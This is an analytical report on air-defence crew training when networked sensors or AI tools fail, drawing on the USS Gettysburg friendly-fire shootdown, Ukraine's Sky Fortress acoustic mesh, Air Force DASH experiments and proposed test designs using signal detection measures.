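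TWZ reports that some people called for a ceasefire and that others ignored or did not hear them. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a fuller account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, months before the Navy released its findings. He wrote that someone on the carrier announced over the air-defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not persistently or forcefully enough, and that a sailor on the cruiser recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking. Eyer relied on unnamed sources, and the published parts of the investigation do not confirm either story, though both would fit its finding about weak backup.

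The investigation also found that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the shot at the second jet. That would have required a very fast response, because the cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute. It is easier to criticise the delay of almost five minutes in which the staff knew that the cruiser might be shooting at its own side and did nothing to prevent a third shot.

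Investigators also faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). The Gettysburg's crew trusted a display that had lost track of friendly aircraft, unlike the Vincennes crew, who erred even though their display was correct.

### What investigators said about training

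The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Over the deployment, the cruiser and the carrier had spent nearly 60 per cent of their time at sea apart. Before they left home, the Navy cut the group's ten-day exercise to two days because it was short of refuelling ships. One official on the group's staff told investigators, "We never really got a chance to learn from the integration." The staff had run through a list of events without time to find out what did not work and try something else.

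That complaint is about the kind of practice as well as the amount, because two days were enough to complete the list, much as a Patriot crew could complete its tables, but not to repeat an event after a mistake. But the public findings do not show that eight more days would have prevented the shootdown. The equipment faults developed or worsened in the weeks before it, so everything might still have been working during a longer exercise in home waters.

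According to the investigation, sailors failed to apply forceful backup "as expected, trained on, and certified". The crew had therefore met the Navy's standard for a skill that it did not use. The investigation also described the sailors' proficiency as deficient, which suggests that certification was a poor measure of what they could do at the end of a long attack. The Navy's team-training research after the Vincennes had treated backup, or correcting colleagues' errors, as a skill that observers could rate in every exercise.

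Fatigue is a plausible but unproven cause. Investigators wrote that "physiological and psychological factors" may have reduced the sailors' ability to understand the situation, but the published passages do not specify which factors. A different investigation, into a jet that the Truman lost in May 2025 when an arresting cable failed, clearly found that tired sailors cut corners. The Gettysburg fired in the middle of the night, but its team had recently come on watch.

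The ship did not properly report its equipment failures up the chain of command, and the strike group left the IFF problems largely unaddressed. Investigators called the assumption that IFF and Link 16 were working an "expectation and false belief", according to Marine Corps Times. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted part of the blame. He wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's equipment and proficiency, and that an accurate assessment would have encouraged a questioning attitude.

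The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. Officials told TWZ the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet and was not due to one crew's neglect. They also said the Navy's surface-warfare training organisation had started 15 initiatives. Breaking Defense reports that a new Office of Warfighting Advantage is responsible for building lessons from mishaps into future training. The admiral who oversaw the investigation recommended sending the investigation report to dozens of units.

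The money went to the equipment, and it is unclear from these announcements whether crews now practise with faulty IFF or an interrupted data link. A senior official told reporters that the Navy could not be fully confident it had addressed everything.

The Navy replaced the Gettysburg's captain in January 2025. The Washington Times describes this as the end of a standard two-year tour, and the Navy has not said publicly whether the shootdown played a part.

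### What a degraded-mode exercise would have exposed

Some of these problems concern how people act when information is missing, and an exercise can reveal them. Others come from software, planning or the shortage of ships. An exercise might reveal a few of those but could not have fixed them.

| Problem | Would an exercise have exposed it? | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The new watch did not know the IFF was faulty | Yes, if the exercise included a change of watch | Training and a handover checklist |
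| The crew treated missing friendly signals as evidence of an enemy | Yes | Training |
| Nobody stopped the captain | Probably, if the captain took part | Training and command |
| The staff took almost five minutes to order a halt | Only if the staff took part | Training and command |
| The crew did not know the plan for returning jets | Yes, in a rehearsal of the actual mission | Planning |
| The radar lost coverage for a helicopter landing as the jets returned | Yes, but avoiding it depends on the flight schedule | Planning |
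| The IFF software was faulty | Not in a simulator; perhaps at sea with real aircraft | Maintenance and engineering |
| The ships spent too little time together | No, because this limited the exercises themselves | Command and resources |

The change of watch is the most useful part of the incident for trainers, because an ordinary simulated battle begins with a fresh crew and a full briefing. An exercise based on the Gettysburg would give one team a known fault in its identification friend or foe (IFF) system, let the team fight for two hours and then bring in a new team. The instructors would leave the fault in the equipment log but not mention it to the new team. Fifteen minutes after the new team took over, with no radar coverage in one sector, two contacts without IFF replies would appear on course for the carrier.

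Observers could then record whether the outgoing team told the incoming team about the fault, and whether anyone asked how many jets were still flying or tried to reach them by radio. They could also give one team member a clear sign that a contact is friendly and see whether that person speaks up, repeats the warning if the captain does not react, and finally orders a halt if the rules allow it.

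The crew should also face a version in which the contacts really are missiles, as the Gettysburg had been doing all evening.

An air-defence crew on land could run almost the same test with a mesh. The outgoing team would know that one group of sensors had been dropping friendly identities, while the incoming team would see only a normal-looking screen. A display that showed the health of each source would make the test easier to pass, and would probably protect a tired crew better than relying on memory at handover.

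Such an exercise might not have changed the outcome in the Red Sea. The strike group already knew that its data link kept failing and that it had trained together for only two days. Another poor result would have helped only if a commander had acted on it, for example by keeping the cruiser with the group or requiring a voice check before any shot at a contact near the carrier.

### Friendly-fire losses in 2026

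US forces lost more aircraft to friendly fire during the war with Iran in 2026. Three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait in March. Press reports say a Kuwaiti fighter shot them down, but no published findings have confirmed this. On 4 December, a US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz and survived. Slayton (2026) reports in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that US Central Command has preliminarily blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" and is continuing its full investigation. If these accounts are right, aircraft rather than ground crews were responsible in both cases. Neither account establishes what the attacking pilots saw or whether AI had helped to identify the targets, and early details can be wrong, as they were in Central Command's first statement about the Gettysburg.

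## Ukraine's acoustic sensor network and crews trained in hours

Since 2022, Ukraine has put up thousands of microphones to listen for low-flying Russian drones and cruise missiles. The network, called Sky Fortress, works out where the drones are heading and sends their tracks to tablets carried by gun crews in pickup trucks. In 2024, a US general said that someone with six hours of training could shoot drones down this way. Short training gave Ukraine many crews quickly, but in six hours people can learn little more than how to use a gun when the network tells them where to look.

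### From a microphone to a gun crew's tablet

Two engineers developed the idea in a garage by putting a microphone and a mobile phone on a six-foot pole, according to General James Hecker, who commanded US Air Forces in Europe. Defense One's *Ukraine's cheap sensors are helping troops fight off waves of Russian drones* quotes him saying each sensor cost $400 to $500.

*Mobility Matters* (Davis, 2024), an article in the US Army's air-defence journal, describes the hardware. A curved reflector about the size of a satellite-television dish focuses sound on a microphone. A box about 30 centimetres square holds an Android phone and a backup battery, and technicians mount it on a mobile-phone tower or another high structure. Machine-learning software classifies the sound. The phones connect to the internet through local mobile networks, and the sensors feed Virazh, Ukraine's national air-defence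 command network, according to Petrov's *Ukraine conflict*, published by the defence publisher Janes.

The crews receive combined sound and radar data. According to UNITED24 Media's *Sky Fortress*, 20 per cent of the targets that enter Ukrainian airspace are tracked only by sound. If that is right, losing every microphone would leave the crews with no track of those targets.

Davis also describes how crews respond to an alert. Operators in a battle management centre see a hostile track and send several mobile groups to points along its expected route. Each crew drives to its coordinates, looks in the direction of the attack and opens fire when it sees the drone. Its weapon may be a Soviet-era heavy machine gun or a Maxim gun from the First World War. By the time the crew starts looking, other people and machines have found the drone, classified it and decided which crews to send.

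Published counts of the sensors rose quickly and then levelled off. Hecker put the number at 6,000 in February 2024 and about 9,500 that July, and UNITED24 Media reported 14,000 in mid-2025. Warsight's *A closer look at Lithuania's Sky Fortress acoustic drone detector system* (2026) gives the latest figure, "allegedly" 14,000 to 15,000. An anonymous engineer on the project told UNITED24 Media that NATO would fund 15,000 new sensors, partly to replace old ones, so the equipment may be improving even if the total is not growing.

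It is unclear how many sensors Ukraine needs. NSATU's *Acoustic Sensor Systems for Artillery and Drone Threat Detection in Ukraine* (2026), a paper from NATO's training and assistance command for Ukraine, puts the network at about 14,000 sensors but also calls for expanding it to about 12,500 for full national protection. The paper relies on press articles, including UNITED24 Media's, and was produced with help from AI, so it does not independently confirm either number.

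### Sky Map and the AI-supported systems of 2026

The company behind Sky Fortress also makes Sky Map, which combines data from radars and other sensors on a display of maps and video. Crews can use it to detect drones and send interceptor drones against them. Reuters' *US turns to Ukrainian counter-drone tech after Iran attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that Ukrainian officers trained US troops on Sky Map at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. Three unnamed people called it a primary command platform of the Ukrainian military. The company and US Central Command declined to comment. Neither Reuters nor Petrov explains which tasks are handled by Sky Map and which by Virazh.

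ArmyInform's *Strengthening Defense Alongside Diplomacy* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said Ukraine aimed to identify every aerial threat in real time and intercept at least 95 per cent of missiles and drones. In March he showed his Lithuanian counterpart autonomous, AI-controlled gun turrets, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Fedorov demonstrates 'small' air defense operations to Lithuanian Defense Minister* (2026).

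UNITED24 (2026), the Ukrainian government's fundraising platform, announced in October that more than 12 Sky Sentinel turrets were protecting Kyiv and that robotic turrets had shot down jet-powered drones. UNITED24 helped pay for the turrets and was still raising money, so it has a reason to publicise successes. The U.S. Army's more detached *Sky Sentinel* (2026) describes a $150,000 heavy machine gun with AI software that detects, tracks and engages drones by itself, but lists short range and bad weather as limitations.

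SkyLock, an aiming aid for anti-aircraft guns, uses target data from a radar to calculate how far ahead of a drone to aim. The claims for it come from people who supply or use it. NV's *Prytula Foundation launches SkyLock training program for Ukrainian forces* quotes a soldier who says it greatly improves a crew's chance of a hit and saves ammunition, but the article gives no hit rates. NV's source for the story is the charity that provided the systems.

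All these systems move work from the crew to the software. With Sky Fortress, the gunner still has to judge how far ahead of a drone to aim. SkyLock also calculates that distance, and Sky Sentinel can operate without a gunner at the weapon.

### What a gunner can learn in six hours

The six-hour claim has three versions, all from Hecker. The War Zone's *Ukraine Using Thousands Of Networked Microphones To Track Russian Drones* quotes him as saying in February 2024 that Ukrainians "train a guy in six hours" to use an anti-aircraft gun. Militarnyi's *US General discussed the work of the Ukrainian acoustic drone detection system* reports him as saying that a soldier learns to read the tablet in those six hours. In July he said that a person with six hours of training "can shoot these down".

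A person can plausibly learn to operate a gun or read a tablet in six hours, but whether they can then hit a drone at night depends on the weapon, the light, the rest of the crew and what they could do before the training. Hecker did not tell reporters whether the trainees were already soldiers or how many passed.

Hecker supported the claim with one attack, in about April 2024, in which Ukraine shot down 80 of 84 drones, or 95 per cent. Militarnyi reports that the acoustic network tracked all 84 and mobile gun teams destroyed the 80. Defense One reports only that the system helped troops shoot them down, so missiles, aircraft or other weapons may also have been involved. The result is good evidence that Ukraine's defence as a whole worked that night. It does not show how much the gunners with six hours of training contributed, because Hecker did not separate their kills from those of experienced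 crews.

A photo caption in UNITED24 Media's article describes another attack, in February 2025, in which Ukraine shot down 87 of 160 drones and decoys, or 54 per cent. Jamming may have stopped some of the other 73. sUAS News' *How Ukraine Hacked Air Defense* (2026), an opinion piece that links to a drone company, cites an average interception rate of about 91 per cent since mid-2024. Such rates are hard to compare unless jammed drones and decoys are counted the same way in each.

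Six hours could plausibly cover loading and aiming the gun, reading a route on a map, and basic safety. That leaves little time to teach the skills a crew needs when the tablet shows nothing.

According to The War Zone, most crews have only short-range means of finding drones themselves, such as thermal sights, night vision and searchlights. As an invented example, suppose a thermal sight shows 10 degrees of the horizon and the gunner needs two seconds for each view. A cue that narrows the search to 30 degrees requires three views, or six seconds. Without a cue, searching the full circle takes 36 views, or 72 seconds. A drone that flies straight over the crew at 50 metres per second, within range of the gun for 1,500 metres on each side, is in range for only 60 seconds. A crew that shoots well with a cue may therefore never fire without one, because the drone can leave range before the gunner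 finds it.

The gunner learns from the network's label that the sound came from a Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia builds as the Geran. As Ukraine launches more interceptor drones, a gunner without that label has more friendly drones to mistake for the target. The problem may be worse in Lithuania, which began deploying a pilot version of Sky Fortress in October 2026. Warsight notes that Ukrainian drones have allegedly strayed into Lithuanian airspace after Russian jamming. A crew could not tell from a correct type label who had sent the drone or why it was there.

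Operators normally decide where each group goes. If the link fails, neighbouring crews have to agree by radio who watches which direction, pass on sightings and avoid firing towards one another.

### When the drones changed their sound

The developers trained the classifier on a large collection of human-labelled sounds. Davis writes that at first it identified a hostile target correctly only half the time. After several rounds of training it had no false positives, meaning it never mistook a harmless sound for a threat. That figure does not count missed drones, so even software that never raised an alarm would have no false positives.

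Russian forces then modified some munitions to change their sound, and the classifier's accuracy fell by 3 per cent. Once the sensors had picked up the new sound a few times, the developers retrained the software and restored its performance. Davis says the loss was small because machine learning recognises patterns instead of requiring an exact match.

The result is encouraging, but neither Davis nor UNITED24 Media, which repeats the figure, reports the accuracy before the change, the size of the test or how long retraining took. It is also unclear which network the figure describes. Davis treats Sky Fortress as a new name for an earlier project called Zvook, whereas UNITED24 Media describes them as separate systems and says Zvook covers 5 per cent of the country.

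A 3 per cent loss can also matter more to a crew than it seems. Suppose the software recognised 95 drones in 100 before the change and 92 afterwards. It would then miss eight instead of five, an increase of 60 per cent. The misses might also fall mostly on the modified drones. If one drone in 20 had the new sound, and the software recognised the rest as well as before, its accuracy on the modified drones would have fallen from 95 to 35 per cent. A crew on the modified drones' route would lose most of its cues, even though the national average had hardly changed.

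Russia has also introduced jet-powered drones. They sound different from the piston-engined Shahed, though the network also listens for cruise missiles, which have jet engines too. A figure published in 2024 does not measure how well the software recognises drones introduced later.

Crews should therefore learn that the network's performance will change, sometimes before anyone tells them. If a crew hears an engine but sees no track, it should report the sound at once to warn its neighbours and help developers collect recordings of new drones. Retraining can reduce the software's errors but also change them, so a crew also needs to know when an update arrives and which sounds it affects. An instructor could play a recording of a new drone while the tablet shows no track and see whether anyone reacts.

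Breaking Defense's *US soldiers learn to identify drones by sound* (2026) covers Project Flytrap 5.0, a US-led exercise in Lithuania in May 2026 where soldiers learned to recognise drones by sight and sound. Sergeant First Class Tyler Harrington, a platoon sergeant, said that some attack drones have a higher, faster buzz than reconnaissance drones. The Army had not yet added this training to its formal curriculum. The skill could help a crew that has lost its tablet, but people who know only last year's drone sounds can make the same mistakes as the software.

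### What crews practise, and with what equipment

The equipment provides some protection against failure. Each early sensor had a backup battery, and The War Zone's *Ukraine's Acoustic Drone Detection Network Eyed By U.S* points out that losing some sensors weakens coverage only in their area. The battery keeps the sensor's phone running, but the phone still needs a mobile network to send its data, and a long power cut could shut down both.

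If a gun crew's tablet stops receiving data, the crew may see only an area with no drones in it. In *Is a Russian drone near you right now?* (Vivdych, 2026), the makers of a public Ukrainian drone map, which is separate from Sky Map, warn that an empty screen does not prove an area is safe. Gun crews need the same warning and a procedure for checking, such as calling the battle management centre at fixed times to confirm that the feed is working.

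Ukraine has made some of its training more systematic. In July 2026, the Serhiy Prytula Foundation, a charity, worked with the General Staff and manufacturers to start a course for SkyLock instructors, who then teach soldiers in their own units. The course's teachers have used the system in combat. By then the foundation had supplied 90 systems to 18 units, an average of five each, so one instructor could teach a typical unit's crews. NV does not give the length of the course or mention practice without the radar feed.

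Such a course could easily include that practice. A crew could first track a practice drone with the radar feed, then repeat the exercise with the feed off, using a thermal sight and estimating the lead by eye. By comparing the two runs, the crew would also learn how much it depends on SkyLock.

Simulators would save the drones and ammunition. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua describes two, Chaika and Muhobyka, that imitate small drones, Shaheds and cruise missiles at different heights, angles and speeds. Soldiers practise with machine guns and shoulder-launched missiles, and have to switch quickly between threats. In Chaika they wear virtual-reality glasses and hold mock weapons. The variety suits practice in searching for and recognising targets, provided instructors do not always tell trainees where to look.

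Recent NATO work has focused more on connecting equipment. *Destroying 9 million drones a year* (Cazalet, 2026) reports on two weeks of NATO experiments in Latvia that ended in October 2026. One part tested secure networks, another tested a shared targeting picture, and a third combined sensors, command systems and weapons against drones. A NATO general described the three parts as a single chain from sensing to acting. These connections are necessary, but making them work does not show what a gun crew can do after one fails.

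The NSATU paper recommends frequent live-fire and simulated exercises that test the operators as well as the sensors. Lithuania's contract for Sky Fortress includes personnel training, according to Militarnyi's *Lithuania Deploys Ukrainian SkyFortress Acoustic Drone Detection System* (2026). The Lithuanian network is still a pilot, so its trainers could include practice without the tablet from the start.

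### The case for many quick crews

The scale of the attacks is the best reason for short training. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day* reports that Ukraine destroyed more than 8,000 drones and missiles in October 2026, or about 260 a day. In September and October 2022 combined, it shot down about 220 Shaheds. Ukraine needs many crews because drones can approach along many routes and a machine gun covers only a small area. Even an expert crew can't stop a drone if it is still in training or 50 kilometres away.

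A short course also suits a job that keeps changing. In *Many Changes Are Underway in Our Air Defense Operations* (February 2026), President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that the way air-defence teams worked in some regions was being "almost completely reorganized". Soldiers who had spent months learning the old arrangement would have had to relearn part of it. Short training is also less risky for machine-gun crews than for Patriot crews, who train for months, because a mistake with a machine gun endangers fewer aircraft.

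One argument for deeper training comes from early 2022, when, according to sUAS News, jamming and the number of threats overwhelmed Ukraine's centralised air defence and units waited for radio calls that never came. Captains and majors then gathered information from radars, flight-tracking apps and volunteers' messages, and made their own decisions. The author has an interest in promoting drones and names no units, but the account fits what Hawley and Mares call adaptive expertise. A gunner with six hours of training lacks those officers' years of service and has little to rely on beyond the procedure on the tablet.

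The work is also growing more complicated. Ukrainska Pravda's *Hunting Shahed and Orlan UAVs* (2026) explains that interceptor drones need trained crews, technical infrastructure and well-organised command. As these drones replace machine guns, a six-hour gunnery lesson will cover less of the training Ukraine needs.

### How a mixed force might compare

A force can train some crews more deeply than others. Suppose it has enough instructor time for 40 short courses, and a deep course takes four times as long. In an attack, each crew gets one chance at a drone. With the mesh, a briefly trained crew succeeds half the time and a deeply trained one 60 per cent of the time. Without it, their rates fall to 5 and 30 per cent. In the last column of the table, each deeply trained crew also finds drones for four neighbours and directs them by radio, which raises the neighbours' rate to 25 per cent.

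| Crews | Drones shot down with the mesh | Without it, each crew working alone | Without it, deep crews guiding neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 brief | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 24 brief, 4 deep | 14.4 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| 10 deep | 6 | 3 | 3 |

All the rates are invented, and a force would have to measure its own. With these numbers, the 40 quick crews do best on average unless the mesh is missing in more than about 60 per cent of attacks. Ukraine's preference for quick training therefore makes sense even for someone who expects the mesh to fail often.

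But an average doesn't show how bad the worst night could be. If the mesh fails during an attack on a power station, the difference between shooting down 2 drones and 5.6 may decide whether the station survives. An enemy that notices the failure will also try to attack while it lasts.

The table also shows that a few expert crews add almost nothing if each defends only itself. They become valuable when they can find targets for their neighbours, so their training has to include giving directions by radio, and the quickly trained crews have to practise following those directions.

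Experienced people reduce the instructor time needed to train a mixed force. If four crews already have the manual skills and need only as much instructor time as a short course, the force can have 36 quick crews and four fallback crews. Under the same assumptions, it would shoot down 20.4 drones with the mesh and 6.2 without it, more than 40 quick crews would in either case.

### Choosing the fallback crews

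A force could start its fallback crews with soldiers who worked in air defence before the network existed, or whose vehicles carry their own radar. They should be in crews that seldom change members, near the places where a gap would do the most damage. Ukraine's defence ministry now has a digital system that analyses every attack, according to NV's *Ukraine boosts air defense, launches digital system to analyze Russian attacks*. Records of where drones got through could help commanders decide where to place fallback crews.

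Each fallback crew needs a sensor that works without the mesh, a radio link that does not use the mesh's mobile network, and authority to direct its neighbours when headquarters is out of reach. Otherwise it may detect a drone but be unable to pass on the warning.

The duty roster matters as much as the number of crews. If four fallback crews each work one night in three, one or two will be on duty each night only if commanders stagger their shifts. Even if each crew on duty guides four neighbours, most of the other crews in the example would still have no help.

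The quick crews need basic preparation too. An extra hour or two could teach them to recognise stale data, call the fallback crew, report what they hear and follow spoken directions to a target. Their standing orders should also be stricter when the mesh is down. For example, the quick crews might hold fire unless the fallback crew has identified the target or the drone is attacking them.

These arrangements work best for announced failures. In a silent failure, the quick crews will keep following a false track because their tablets look normal, so fallback crews have to compare the mesh with their own sensors during ordinary attacks and warn the others when the two disagree. Fallback crews can also make mistakes, and a quick crew following radio directions is no better placed to notice an error than one following a tablet. Before a quick crew fires, one member should look for anything that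 contradicts the directions, such as an object moving much too fast to be a propeller drone.

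## Testing whether a crew can decide without the mesh

A force that relies on its crews to work without an AI sensor mesh needs to test whether they can. The best-documented public evaluations only partly show this. The US Army tested new Patriot software after the 2003 shootdowns, but the results were unclear because the crews had learned too little beforehand. The US Air Force has compared teams with and without AI since 2025, but its published accounts do not describe taking the AI away from a team that had come to rely on it. A sound test would include this step and count both the threats a crew misses and the friendly aircraft it attacks.

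### Patriot's software test after 2003

Engineers wrote a software package called Post-Deployment Build 6 to correct many of the faults behind the shootdowns. The Army tried it in an operational test, in which soldiers use new equipment in conditions meant to resemble combat. The Army also tried a larger fire coordination centre at the battalion command post, similar to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser. Hawley and his team evaluated how the soldiers performed.

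The soldiers prepared from autumn 2005 to summer 2006, completing their training events but not meeting the performance objectives. In the test, friendly-fire errors were still "all-too-frequent", as were the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks, wrongly matched tracks and lost network connections. Test planners often rewrote events so that weak crews could cope with them. Hawley calls the result a "hollow test", a US Government Accountability Office term for a test that takes place as required but from which people learn little about the system.

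When an unprepared crew does badly in a test, evaluators can't tell whether the software or the crew is at fault. If the crew does well in an easier version of the test, the evaluators learn little about either. The Army therefore had no clear way to judge how much the new software or the coordination centre had helped.

Testers wanted to assess the operators' contribution mostly with questionnaires, although the Army had never checked that operators could make up for the software's errors. Hawley thought questionnaires insufficient because people new to a system often "don't know what they don't know". For the same reason, a mesh crew's confidence that it would spot a false label is weak evidence that it would.

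Hawley gives no error counts, but the Army's evaluation centre also concluded that the new software demanded more of operators than the training standard required. A decade later, Hawley reported that such errors continued in tests of upgrades when events did not go as planned.

### The Air Force's experiments with AI

The Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) is a series of US Air Force experiments in Las Vegas. Software teams spend about two weeks building AI tools, and battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons, try them in simulated combat. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* reports that American and Canadian personnel took part in the first experiment. According to MilitarySpot, they ran a scenario without machine help before using the tools. Breaking Defense's report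 on the same experiment quotes the Air Force as saying that the tools made decisions seven times faster.

In the second experiment, seven software teams built tools to choose the best available weapon for a target. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) explains that developers first watched crews work without AI. The final runs compared the speed, quantity and quality of the solutions people produced with and without the tools. Researchers also collected data on workload and teamwork, but the announcement gives no figures for either.

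The table gives the main results of the next stages. The DASH 2 times come from Breaking Defense (2025), and the DASH 3 times come from Henley's Air Force article, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The last row covers MASH, an experiment that combined the tools from the first three experiments. It relies on one captain's account, which Henley quotes in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*.

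| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Three plans in about 16 minutes | Ten plans in about eight seconds |
| DASH 3, 2025 | About 19 minutes, with 48% of plans workable | Under a minute, with 97% workable for the best tool |
| MASH, May 2026 | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six tasks in the same time |

AI clearly produced plans much faster, but the evidence on quality is harder to interpret. DefenseScoop reports that the tools in DASH 2 made about as many errors as people did. Two tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Roughly 70 per cent of one tool's solutions were valid. At that rate, 90 of 300 options would be invalid. The tools ranked their options, which may have kept people from seeing many of the bad ones, but TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*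 reports that people still had to watch for nonsensical proposals.

DASH 3 compared the best tool with typical human performance. The 97 per cent figure describes the options the tool offered, and a team could still choose badly among them. The organisers saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant AI output), but Breaking Defense (2026) cites other Air Force tests in which planning algorithms made subtle errors. In MASH, the captain compared the team's work with the tool to the same team's work a week earlier, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The Air Force was still analysing the data in July, when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) appeared.

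None of these results measures how well a team would work after losing its AI. In the runs without AI, battle managers worked much as they had before the tools existed, whereas a crew that loses the mesh may have spent months or years letting software do the searching and sorting. Two crews might both identify an aircraft in ten seconds with the mesh, but without it one might need 40 seconds and the other three minutes.

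The tasks also differ, because DASH teams planned how to strike targets that somebody had already identified, while an air-defence crew must first decide whether an object is a target. The Air Force could make its experiments more like the mesh problem by letting a team use the tools for several months and then switching them off during a run, or by inserting wrong recommendations. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that later experiments will include ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems would make the experiments more relevant to air defence, but the article does not mention runs in which the AI fails.

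### One crew, three conditions

A test of degraded mode has to change the state of the mesh and keep everything else as equal as possible. Suppose a unit has 12 crews, and its instructors draw lots to choose six to train with mesh failures. The other six, the comparison crews, spend the same number of hours in the simulator with a working mesh. If the comparison crews got no simulator time, the first six might do better simply because they had practised more. The Navy's coordination experiment after the Vincennes shootdown had this weakness.

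Every crew then fights three simulated battles. In one the mesh works, in another it shuts down and the screen shows that it has, and in the third it keeps running but gives some aircraft false labels. The test writers prepare three scenarios, A, B and C, that the crews have not seen. Each has the same number of threats and friendly aircraft, the same pace and a similar amount of evidence for identifying each one, but the terrain, aircraft and timing differ. Crews from another unit can play the scenarios first to check that they are equally difficult.

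The order has to vary because a crew may be more tired, or more practised, by its third battle. The scenarios also have to rotate. If scenario B were easy and always came with the lost mesh, crews would seem better at handling the loss than they are. Both groups follow the plan below, which uses all six possible orders and pairs each scenario with each condition twice.

| Crew | First battle | Second battle | Third battle |
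|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Working (A) | Lost (B) | Silently wrong (C) |
| 2 | Lost (C) | Silently wrong (A) | Working (B) |
| 3 | Silently wrong (B) | Working (C) | Lost (A) |
| 4 | Working (A) | Silently wrong (C) | Lost (B) |
| 5 | Lost (C) | Working (B) | Silently wrong (A) |
| 6 | Silently wrong (B) | Lost (A) | Working (C) |

A crew that discovers a false label in its first battle will be more suspicious in the next two. Rotation spreads this effect across the conditions but doesn't remove it, so evaluators should also analyse the first battles separately. For the same reason, they shouldn't give crews a practice test of silent failures before the course, because it would give the comparison crews some of the training they are supposed to lack. Evaluators can instead use earlier scores with a working mesh to check that the two groups started at the same level.

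If the course works, the trained crews should do better than the comparison crews when the mesh is lost or wrong, and about as well when it works. If they reject more correct labels than the comparison crews, the course has taught them to distrust the mesh too much.

All 12 crews return after a delay, perhaps 90 days, for three new battles. If the trained crews have lost their lead by then, the unit needs a shorter refresher interval. The comparison crews take the failure course straight after this second test, so they don't stay unprepared longer than necessary. With only six crews in each group, the test can reliably detect only a large effect, but several battalions could pool their results if they used the same scenarios and scoring.

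### What evaluators record

| Measure | How to record it | A mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice the failure | Time from the start of the fault until someone questions the picture | Leaving out crews that never notice |
| Correct engagements | Threats the crew fires at in time | Ignoring shots that came too late to help |
| Wrongful engagements | Friendly or civilian aircraft the crew fires at | Including too few friendly aircraft |
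| Missed threats | Threats that get past without a shot | Blaming the crew's judgement for a jammed gun |
| Workload | Each member's rating straight after the battle | Telling members the result before they rate it |
| Situation awareness | Answers to set questions during a pause | Asking about details that no decision depends on |
| Communication | Who told whom, when, and whether it was true | Counting messages without checking them |

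Suppose four of six crews notice a false label after one, two, three and four minutes, and the other two never do. An average of 2.5 minutes would leave out the two worst crews. It is more honest to report that four of the six noticed, all within four minutes.

Situation awareness is harder to measure because it happens in people's heads. Patriot soldiers gave Drzymala and colleagues contradictory accounts of how evaluators judged it. Some said evaluators observed it directly, while others said evaluators only inferred it, and sometimes a lack of it became evident only in the after-action review. The researchers called for standard measures, and set questions would make the judgement more consistent. An evaluator could pause the battle, blank the screens and ask each person where the nearest unknown aircraft is, what it will probably do next and which sensors are working. The evaluator has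 to announce the pause, or the crew may mistake the blank screens for a mesh failure.

For communication, evaluators can add the Navy's rating scales for teamwork to their recordings.

### Telling skill from caution

Cobb and colleagues point out that a crew can misjudge a contact in two ways. It can let a hostile weapon through because it looks friendly, or attack a friend because it looks hostile. They report that research on Patriot training in the nine years to 2014 dealt largely with attacks on friends. But a crew that never fired would get the best score on a test that counted only those attacks, even though it would defend nothing.

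Signal detection theory is a statistical method for measuring separately how well a crew can tell threats from friendly aircraft and how readily it calls a contact hostile. In this model, the crew gives every contact a score for how hostile it seems, and calls any with a score above a threshold hostile. Threats score higher on average, but the scores for threats and friendly aircraft form two overlapping bell curves. The crew's sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations.

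Nobody can see these curves, but evaluators can estimate the distance from two percentages:

d′ = z(share of threats called hostile) − z(share of friendly aircraft called hostile)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. It turns 50 per cent into 0, 84 per cent into about 1 and 16 per cent into about −1. Any spreadsheet can calculate it. In an invented example, a crew with a working mesh calls 96 per cent of threats hostile, but also 2 per cent of friendly aircraft. Without the mesh, those figures are 80 per cent and 10 per cent.

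With the mesh: d′ = 1.75 − (−2.05) = 3.8

Without it: d′ = 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.1

The crew has become worse at telling the two apart. It could reduce its wrongful calls by raising its threshold, but it would then miss more threats:

| Crew | Threats called hostile | Friendly aircraft called hostile | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the mesh | 96% | 2% | 3.8 |
| Without it | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |
| Without it, more cautious | 53% | 2% | 2.1 |
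| Without it, extremely cautious | 17% | 0.1% | 2.1 |
| Never calls anything hostile | 0% | 0% | No result |

The more cautious crew without the mesh is as safe for friendly aircraft as the crew with the mesh, but it recognises only about half the threats. A commander who looked only at how often friendly aircraft were called hostile would see no loss of skill. The formula gives no result for the crew that never calls anything hostile, because that crew has not shown that it can tell threats from friendly aircraft.

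The threshold for firing also depends on orders. A crew needs less evidence to fire under "weapons free" than under "weapons tight", so evaluators have to keep the weapons control status the same in all three battles.

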